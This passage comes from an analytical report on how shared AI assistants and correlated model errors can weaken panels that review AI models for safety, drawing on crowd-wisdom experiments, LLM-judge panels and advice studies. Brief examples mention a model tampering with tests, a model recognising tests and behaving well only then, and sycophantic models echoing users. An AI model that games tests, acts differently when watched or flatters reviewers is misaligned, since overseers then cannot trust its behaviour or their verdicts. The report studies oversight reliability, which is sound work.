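In the decentralised networks, exchange improved the estimates. The standard deviation within groups fell by 43%, but the error of the group's average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. This error decreased in 12 of the 13 trials. Individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% among people who revised alone. Revising alone did not significantly change the accuracy of the group's average.

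Becker attributes the improvement to how people revised their estimates. Participants whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less, even after the researchers accounted for accurate estimates tending to be closer to the neighbours' estimates. People who revise less draw others' estimates towards their own, so the more accurate participants gained influence without anyone knowing who they were.

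Suppose, for example, that the model tampered with tests in 10% of the logs. One reviewer estimates 11% and another 20%, so their average is 15.5%. They see each other's estimates and revise once. If the first reviewer keeps 80% of the weight on their own estimate and the second keeps 40%, the new estimates are 12.8% and 14.6%, and the average improves to 13.7%. If the first keeps 40% and the second, who was less accurate, keeps 80%, the estimates become 16.4% and 18.2%, and the average worsens to 17.3% even though the reviewers have again moved closer together.

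In the centralised networks, the standard deviation fell by 42%, almost exactly as much as in the decentralised networks, but the group's average did not reliably improve. The error of the average fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate would pull the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it would pull the group away. Across the tasks, the distance the group's average moved had a correlation of 0.92 with the distance between that average and the central person's estimate at the start.

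Diversity fell by nearly the same amount in the two kinds of network, so a loss of diversity doesn't show whether exchange has helped. Using simulations based on the Lorenz data, Becker also argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the decentralised groups.

Conversation may do more than an exchange of numbers does. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a live event individually wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

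The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. Answering a second time doesn't explain this, since new answers to the questions that nobody discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The researchers also applied seven simple rules to the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or giving confident people more weight, but none reproduced the groups' accuracy. In a follow-up with 100 people in the laboratory, participants mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

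Twenty people in four conversations could beat 1,400 because averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. Beyond a certain size, the large crowd therefore gained very little from extra members, while the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates. That advantage probably depends on questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower, where someone can suggest a useful way to work out the answer. It's less clear that a minute's discussion would correct a shared misunderstanding about what a model's behaviour means.

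The separation between groups also mattered. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised estimates from people in different groups, the error was on average 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of people drawn from fewer groups. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's estimates before discussion. Nine reviewers who talk in three separate groups could in principle get some of the same benefit, but they would again share a source if all three groups asked the same assistant what the logs contain.

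### The danger of one central source

In each of these experiments, the result depended on how much influence each person had and whether the more accurate people had more. The mathematical model in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows why a source that everyone consults is a risk. In the model, people begin with independent, noisy estimates and repeatedly replace them with weighted averages of their own and their neighbours' opinions. As the society grows, everyone's opinion converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

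Once everyone has reached agreement, the final opinion is a weighted average of the initial estimates. Each person's weight *w* measures their influence, and the weights add up to one. If the initial errors are independent and equally variable, the final opinion is as accurate as the simple average of 1/(sum of *w*²) independent judges. That number is nine when nine people have equal influence. It falls to about 3.6 if one person has a weight of one half and the other eight share the rest equally. If a million people share the rest equally, it is only about four.

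In a simple star network, the central person's initial estimate counts for half of the consensus reached after many rounds, however large the network is. This assumes that everyone puts the same share of weight on their own opinion, that the outer members give the rest to the central person, and that the central person spreads the rest evenly over the outer members. The central person has this much influence, even without being especially persuasive, because everyone else listens to them while they divide their own attention among all the others.

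An AI assistant can have even more influence than this, because a person at the centre takes at least some account of what the others think. If an assistant gives every reviewer the same estimate and doesn't change it, its share of their estimates approaches 100% as they keep consulting it. A reviewer who gives the assistant only 30% of the weight each time, but consults it five times on the same question, ends up with an estimate that is 83% the assistant's.

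An equal distribution of influence isn't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They measured whether the first estimates for each task were spread fairly symmetrically or included a long tail of very high guesses. Decentralised influence gave better results when the estimates were symmetrical, but centralised influence did when there was a long tail. This is because a few absurd guesses distort an equally weighted average, while a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one.

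This helps to reconcile the experiments, but the exception is narrower than it first appears. For the Swiss murder estimates, a geometric mean or a median would also have limited the effect of the absurd guesses, without giving anyone special influence. Votes on whether a model is safe have no long tail. Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical estimates with an objective, non-negative answer, which excludes most of the fuzzy judgments in a safety case.

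Whether more accurate people have more influence also varies by setting. In Becker's decentralised groups, accurate people tended to hold their ground, which helped the groups, but panels can't rely on this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge unfamiliar scientific and technological claims after reading two AI systems argue opposite sides. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when panels without diverse members deliberated, judges who began in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges who began in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, even when the correct minority was more confident. In diverse panels, the reverse happened.

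### Earnings forecasts and drug approvals

Most of these experiments used questions in which the participants had no professional stake. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang found a similar conflict between individual and group accuracy on Estimize, a website where professional and amateur analysts forecast companies' earnings. They used the site's records to measure how much of the available information, including other users' forecasts, each user viewed before forecasting. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it included less private information.

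Records alone could not establish the cause, since people may look at other forecasts more often when a company is hard to predict. Da and Huang therefore persuaded Estimize to run experiments that hid others' forecasts of randomly chosen stocks from randomly chosen users. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast without seeing them. In November 2015 the site switched to a "blind" system, in which users had to submit a forecast before they could see anyone else's.

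Each reviewer with a shared adviser also improved while the panel got worse. Estimize is closer to a safety panel than a candy-counting task is, because its forecasters have their own information to contribute and its users want the group's answer. It differs from a safety panel in that companies publish their earnings within weeks, so forecasters can learn whom to trust and researchers can discover that the consensus has gotten worse.

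Drug advisory committees are panels of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote one after another, in front of their colleagues. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting because it was concerned that early votes were swaying later ones. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord modelled the votes from the sequential period and found evidence of herding.

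Such evidence is harder to interpret than a randomised experiment. Late voters may agree with early ones because the data on the drug are clear, so researchers need a statistical model to separate copying from shared evidence. Simply comparing how often committees agreed before and after the change would also be misleading if the later committees considered drugs that were easier or harder to judge. Simultaneous voting removes only the influence of the votes themselves, because members still read the same documents, hear the same presentations and listen to one another's comments before they vote.

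### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts' judgments can be correlated even if they never meet. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Stephen Broomell and David Budescu modeled an expert's judgment as a weighted combination of cues, which are pieces of evidence such as test results, plus some random inconsistency. In their model, the correlation between two experts depends especially on how closely the cues are related. It also depends on how many cues there are, how differently the experts weight them and how consistently they apply those weights.

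Broomell and Budescu analysed the correlation between experts' judgments, which arises partly because good experts respond to the same truth. A small change to their analysis gives the correlation between experts' errors. Suppose a laboratory runs several tests that each estimate, with some error, how often a model misbehaves. Two reviewers each base their estimate on two of the tests. The table shows the correlation between the reviewers' errors when the tests' errors are independent and when each pair of tests has an error correlation of 0.5.

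| What the two reviewers use | Tests err independently | Tests' errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same two tests, with the same weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same two tests, weighted 3:1 by one reviewer and 1:3 by the other | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| One test in common, with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| No tests in common, with equal weights | 0 | 0.67 |

The last row shows why giving reviewers different evidence may not be enough. Two reviewers who read none of the same results still have an error correlation of 0.67 if the tests tend to fail together. Tests could easily fail together if one team designed them all, or if the model recognised them all as tests and behaved well for that reason. Programmers who worked separately have likewise written programs that failed on the same inputs.

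Random inconsistency makes reviewers' errors less correlated. If each reviewer also made careless mistakes that varied as much as the errors that came from the tests, every figure in the table would be half as large, but each reviewer would be less accurate.

Shared training affects these figures mainly by influencing which cues people use and how much weight they give them. Alignment researchers who learned from the same papers may all treat a model's written reasoning as strong evidence and its behaviour in long, dull tasks as weak evidence. If that weighting is wrong, their judgments will share the error. An AI assistant can have the same effect if it supplies a summary that becomes everyone's main cue, or leads people to emphasise the same features of a log. It can also make the panel's cues more varied by directing a reviewer to evidence that none of the others had considered.

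Kevin Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) used a collection of studies associated with Delft University of Technology, in which specialists estimated quantities relevant to a practical risk. The specialists also answered calibration questions whose answers the analysts knew, so their errors could be compared. Wilson found that the errors of experts in the same study were often dependent, although most mathematical methods of combining expert judgments assume they are independent.

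It is difficult to say exactly how dependent experts' errors are, because these studies often have only about ten calibration questions. With ten questions, two experts whose errors are unrelated can easily show a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. Correlations across many studies are more informative than the figure for any one pair, but they describe specialists in other fields and can't be applied directly to people who evaluate AI systems.

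The evidence rules out full independence as a realistic starting point, so comparing a panel with fully independent judges overstates how much AI weakens it. If shared training and evidence already give the nine reviewers an error correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges before they use the assistant. If the assistant raises the correlation to 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8. The loss due to the assistant is then less than one judge, while a comparison with full independence would suggest a loss of more than seven.

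## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The nine reviewers could each use a model from a different company instead of sharing one assistant. This would make their errors less alike only if the models make different mistakes, but several large comparisons suggest that models often make the same ones.

### Measuring the similarity of mistakes

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may choose different wrong answers. Researchers therefore often measure how frequently two models' answers match on the questions both got wrong. With four options per question, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

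This figure leaves out how often the models are wrong together, while error correlation leaves out which wrong answers they give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of both, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models give the same answer, *c*, with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so, *c*₀:

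CAPA = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

Suppose three pairs of models answer 100 four-option questions, and every model gets 80 right. Two unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time (0.8²) and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2²/3), so their expected agreement, *c*₀, is 0.653.

| Pair | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Agreement when both err | Error correlation | CAPA |
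|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and H | 70 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| I and J | 65 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| K and L | 70 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Models G and H give the same answer to 76 questions, so their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.31. When models I and J are both wrong, they give the same answer at the same rate as G and H, but they are both wrong half as often. Models K and L have the same error correlation as G and H, but they usually give different wrong answers, so someone comparing their answers would notice that at least one was wrong.

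The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not only its top choice. If the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so their rate of agreement when both err is always 100% and therefore uninformative. In this case, if the models are equally accurate, CAPA calculated from their verdicts equals their error correlation.

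### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on another leaderboard, Helm. On Helm, pairs of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

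Random choice is too low a baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Among 18 models from six families, they still found pairs that failed together more often than expected, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test is demanding because it attributes mistakes that every model makes to the difficulty of the question.

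Accuracy is a better predictor than developer of whether two models make similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, agreement on errors was about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Again, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

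Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel much like the one our laboratory might assemble. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some sentence pairs being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

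Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth four to six independent judges, but this comparison favours people. The "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli simulated human panels by drawing answers at random from those same people. The 100 people could therefore find the same cases hard, but a majority of them could never be wrong about the same case.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety-related responses, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

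Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and every model gave the right answer in those cases, models that scored 92% would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.36, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping some reference answers barely changed the correlation, but they tested ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would outnumber the few false ones.

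Other work suggests that bad answer keys are only part of the explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those answers barely changed the models' average errors.

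Pairwise correlation can also understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on their correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

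### Choosing models that fail differently

Adding weaker models to a panel can make its members' errors less alike. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. On the safety-related responses, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the panel of three scored 68.0%.

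Brand is a poor guide to which AI models will make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an automated auditor from another model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the judge it was meant to check. Across the experiment's six arrangements, a second stage helped most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced, regardless of model family.

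Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing families may achieve little. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by coincidence, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and *r* is 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while keeping *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

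Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models' internal states provide more independent checks than their written answers. Two models might give the same answer for different internal reasons, so tools that read their internal activity could in principle fail on different cases. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this activity whether a claim is true, using 15 open-weight models and five sets of claims.

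The probes shared fewer errors than the models' outputs, almost entirely because they were more accurate. The two methods were set to accept the same share of claims overall. The two models' outputs both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while the two probes both accepted 9.1%. The overlap expected by coincidence fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples but didn't train the models this way before reading their outputs.

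Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly.

Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, and the check misses the error. A laboratory could therefore use this check to show that two models share errors, but not to rule out shared errors.

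### Why models resemble one another

One proposed cause of shared mistakes is common training data, since developers all draw heavily on the public internet. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they had the same base architecture. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the data is responsible, because related models can have much else in common. The finding also doesn't explain why models with different architectures from different companies make similar mistakes.

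Another possibility is that companies use similar preference training, in which people or other models rate a model's responses and the developer adjusts the model to produce higher-rated ones. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models that had received further training to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tried to test this explanation directly by applying one version of preference training to three small models. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the training was very light, using about 200 examples, and the direction of the effect changed when the researchers left out some of the models.

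Developers also use one model's outputs to train another, a practice called distillation. Kuai and colleagues cite work by Wadhwa and others (2025) showing that the trained model often keeps recognisable traces of the model it learned from. Distillation can make models more alike, but this finding doesn't establish how much of the similarity between leading companies' models comes from it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It suggests shared data, preference training and architecture as explanations but doesn't test them. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even Mamba models, which have a quite different architecture, might not make errors that are much more diverse. The evidence that accurate models make similar mistakes is much stronger than the evidence for any particular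 cause.

### How people use several AI advisers

A reviewer could also consult several models and compare their answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment with 348 people, most of whom received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. They predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an answer, read the advisers' predictions and explanations, and answered again.

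Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy in predicting income was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. For dating, the typical participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. The reoffending task showed no significant difference. Five advisers gave no further improvement.

People found unanimous advice hard to resist. On the income task, participants who were initially right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

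A unanimous answer deserves more weight if the advisers err independently. By a formula from Sasahara and colleagues, if three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. The same is true of a three-to-two split among five, which may help explain why participants gained nothing from such close votes. But if the three advisers always make the same mistakes, their unanimous answer is also right only 70% of the time.

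Tsuchiya and Baba used simple statistical models as advisers, each set to be exactly 70% accurate, and chose models whose predictions varied. A language model wrote the advisers' explanations. Leading language models may be more accurate but give less varied answers, so a reviewer who consults several of them may be less likely to see the one dissenting answer that helped the study's participants keep a correct view.

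Asking one model the same question several times is a cheaper alternative, but it can't correct the model's typical mistake. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if a model is right less than half the time on a particular question, collecting more answers makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. The study of 15 small models similarly found that one model's repeated estimates varied independently around the same average error.

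### Models that tell users what they already think

Nine reviewers who use the same model might receive different advice, because language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they adjust their answers to suit the user's views. A personalised assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations could do this even if the user doesn't state a view.

Models change their answers in response to other opinions. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) in which seeing simulated peers agree on a wrong answer caused models to miss questions they had answered correctly alone. They made fewer of these errors when a peer argued for the correct answer. The experiment concerned peers, so it is only indirect evidence about how models treat their users. Some answers vary little between users, as in Anthropic's biological and chemical tests.

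In the earlier example of a shared adviser, each reviewer is 70% accurate alone and adopts the assistant's answer 60% of the time, and the assistant's own answer is right in 85% of cases. To see what flattery could do to this panel, suppose the assistant sometimes repeats the reviewer's existing view instead of giving its own answer.

| What the assistant does | One reviewer is right | The majority of nine is right | Error correlation |
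|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone its own answer | 79.0% | 86.0% | 0.28 |
| Repeats the reviewer's view half the time | 74.5% | 90.1% | 0.06 |
| Always repeats the reviewer's view | 70.0% | 90.1% | 0 |

Compared with candid advice, flattery makes each reviewer less accurate but the panel more accurate, because it preserves the differences between reviewers. The panel still does no better than it would without an assistant, and the reviewers may be more confident because the assistant appeared to confirm their views.

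That confidence could do harm if the reviewers then discussed the case. In Becker's decentralised groups, exchanging estimates helped because people who were further from the truth changed their minds more. An assistant that reassured everyone might make the mistaken reviewers as stubborn as the correct ones.

The table also assumes that the reviewers' own errors are independent. If all nine had learned in training to treat a rewritten test as routine debugging, a flattering assistant would have confirmed that mistake for each of them, while a candid one might have corrected it.

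## Does using the same AI make people's errors more alike?

In the shared-adviser example, reviewers adopt the AI's answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Real people may be more selective, or less. Most research on AI advice doesn't show whether people's mistakes fall on the same cases, because it compares individuals' accuracy with and without the advice. To find out, researchers have to give many people the same cases, with known answers, and record who got which ones wrong.

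### Medical novices reading lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, in which 576 medical trainees new to radiology learned to tell cancerous nodules from benign ones on chest scans. The trainees heard an hour's lecture, watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then judged 30 scans individually. Fifteen scans showed cancers that surgeons had removed and laboratories had confirmed. The other fifteen showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years.

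The AI was an image-reading system trained on more than 40,000 patients' cases, not a language model. It outlined the nodule, listed seven measurements and gave a probability that the nodule was malignant. If a probability of 50% or more is counted as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong and paid a bonus to the most accurate 3%.

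In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84, which differed in when they saw the AI's output. The researchers then treated every possible trio within a group as a committee that decided by majority vote. The members never conferred, so a committee's accuracy depended only on how accurate its members were and how their mistakes overlapped. The last column gives the dependence penalty in percentage points.

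| When trainees saw the AI's output | One trainee right | Committee of three right | Committee right if errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Using the AI while judging made each trainee more accurate and more than halved the penalty. The committees therefore gained about 12 points, while a single trainee gained less than 8. The opposite happened to the nine reviewers in the shared-adviser example.

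The trainees who never saw the AI's output had a penalty of 5.1 points even though they did not see one another's verdicts, perhaps partly because they had attended the same lecture and workshop. They shared a tendency to see cancer where there was none, and unaided committees called 41.5% of the benign scans malignant. Committees that used the AI while judging did so for only 13.2%, so the AI had largely corrected this shared mistake.

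The correction came with more missed cancers for committees that used the AI only while judging. They missed 21.6% of the cancers, compared with 17.5% for unaided committees. Committees of trainees who also saw the AI's output in the workshop missed 9.1%. A panel that judges whether a model is dangerous may care more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. If so, a smaller dependence penalty and a higher overall accuracy could both hide the fact that the panel has become worse.

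When the trainees saw the AI's output only in the workshop, the penalty rose from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Their committees were still more accurate than the unaided ones, but they gained less than they would have if the members had erred independently. He et al. suggest that the AI-assisted workshop led everyone to approach the scans the same way, whereas advice on a particular scan gave each trainee something to compare with their own reading. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't record how the trainees reasoned.

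### How alike were the trainees' errors?

He and colleagues also calculated a common-error index. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, and averaged these counts over all the trainee's mistakes. A trainee who misread two scans, one that five others also misread and one that six others did, would score 5.5. The average score was 47.1 for the group that never saw the AI's output, 41.3 for the group that saw it only in the workshop, 25.7 for the group that saw it only while judging, and 21.2 for the group that saw it both times.

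Some of this fall is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If using the AI while judging had reduced the error rate on every scan by the same proportion, the index would have fallen from 47.1 to about 36, so greater accuracy explains about half of the fall to 25.7. For the workshop group, the same calculation gives 42.5, so accuracy explains roughly four-fifths of the much smaller fall to 41.3.

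The index also gives a rough estimate of the error correlation, which adjusts for accuracy. Each trainee had 83 companions, so a score of 47.1 means that when one unaided trainee misread a scan, about 57% of the others did too, compared with 32% on an average scan. If *c* is the share of others who are wrong on a scan that one person got wrong, and *e* is the overall error rate, the formula from the beginning of this report becomes (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). This gives an error correlation of about 0.36 for the unaided trainees, 0.29 for the workshop group, 0.09 for those who used the AI only while judging, and 0.08 for those who had it in both phases. These figures are approximate because the index weights every trainee equally, regardless of how many mistakes they made.

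For the workshop group, the error correlation was slightly lower than without AI, but the dependence penalty was higher. This can happen because the penalty also depends on accuracy and on how often all three members err together. At these levels of accuracy, independent voting adds more when the members are more accurate, so dependence between their errors can remove a larger gain. The paper describes AI assistance in training as making errors more homogeneous, but its figures support a weaker claim, that the assistance improved individuals while leaving most of their shared errors in place.

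A second experiment, with 240 trainees, produced a similar pattern. One group used the AI for the first 15 scans, another saw a reduced version of its output in the workshop, and a third never saw its output. All three judged the last 15 scans unaided. On those scans, the dependence penalty was 2.6 points for the group that had used the AI and 5.2 for the group that had never seen its output, so the benefit lasted at least a short time after trainees stopped using the AI. The group that saw the reduced output was more accurate than the group that saw none (82.4% compared with 77.8%) but had a slightly larger penalty, 5.8 points.

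The trainees were also fairly good at rejecting bad advice. Those who used the AI only while judging departed from its advice in 66.7% of their judgments on the five scans it got wrong, and in 22.8% on the scans it got right. In the shared-adviser example, the reviewers were right in only 28% of the cases where the adviser was wrong. This difference helps explain why an AI with 83% accuracy improved the committees, even though the adviser in the example had to be right about 89.5% of the time for a panel of nine to do as well with it as without it.

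The comparison is less favourable to the AI for two reasons. First, He and colleagues don't report how the unaided trainees did on those five scans, so the AI may have misled some people who would otherwise have been right. Second, the committees had only three members. Even in the shared-adviser example, the adviser helped panels of up to five and harmed only larger ones, so these results don't establish that a committee of nine trainees would have gained as much.

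The setting also made it easier to resist the AI. The trainees could see the scan throughout, the AI marked where to look, and a wrong answer could cost them a bonus. A safety reviewer who opens the original log and uses an assistant to find the relevant lines is in a similar position, unlike one who reads only the assistant's summary.

### Forecasters with and without AI advice

Forecasts are also useful for studying shared errors, because they can be checked against what happened. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* uses 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. In the first of its three studies, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each question. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models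 had probably seen in training.

The study's measure of error, the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), exaggerates this correlation. If two forecasters answered every question with unrelated random numbers between 40% and 60%, both would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors reportedly correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

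In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and 179 of the questions were open both before and after its release. For these, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but the outcomes explained most of this shift, since people and models both tended to favour the correct answer. After Spiro allowed for the outcomes, a model forecast 10 points above the community's was associated with an extra rise of only 0.2 points in the community's forecast (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

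This is weak evidence that there was no influence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed around 500 questions to do so reliably. The later forecasts came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three models existed. Metaculus summarises its community's view with a type of median, which would hardly move if a minority copied an AI's answers. The community was much more accurate than the models, so its members had good reason to ignore the models' answers. A shift in the community's forecast also wouldn't show whether individual members' errors had become more alike.

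The third study compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT's release, the community overestimated the probability of the same kinds of events as the models later did. On technology questions, for example, both sets of forecasts were about 25 percentage points too high on average. Across five topics, the correlation between the two sets of biases was 0.87 for questions that resolved before the release and −0.28 for those that resolved afterwards. Spiro infers that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training data. With only five topics and 60 questions in the later period, the apparent reversal could easily be due to chance.

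If Spiro's inference is right, consulting a model would often confirm a mistake that forecasters already shared. The AI would then add less correlation to their errors than an adviser whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs, but it would also be less likely to correct them.

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI advice more directly, in a randomised experiment. Its 991 participants answered six numerical forecasting questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Each participant had one of three AI assistants. One ran on GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. Another ran on the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The third was a weaker model that would not give forecasts.

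The preprint *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested the prediction that two stronger AI assistants would make a group's combined forecast less accurate, because many people might anchor on the same number. Individual accuracy improved with both assistants, but the data didn't consistently support the prediction about the group. This is mildly reassuring about combining forecasts, but the study's six questions are too few to measure how strongly people's errors correlate across cases. Better individual forecasts may also have offset a loss of diversity.

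### An adviser chosen for being wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the effects of AI advice that is nearly always bad. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details rarely mentioned in online text and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that usually got those details wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

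People rarely answered "I don't know" when they had access to the AI. In one experiment, they declined to answer 44% of the questions without it and 3% with it. Across the experiments, when nobody was paid for accuracy, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up correct answers in favour of the AI's. Yet confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

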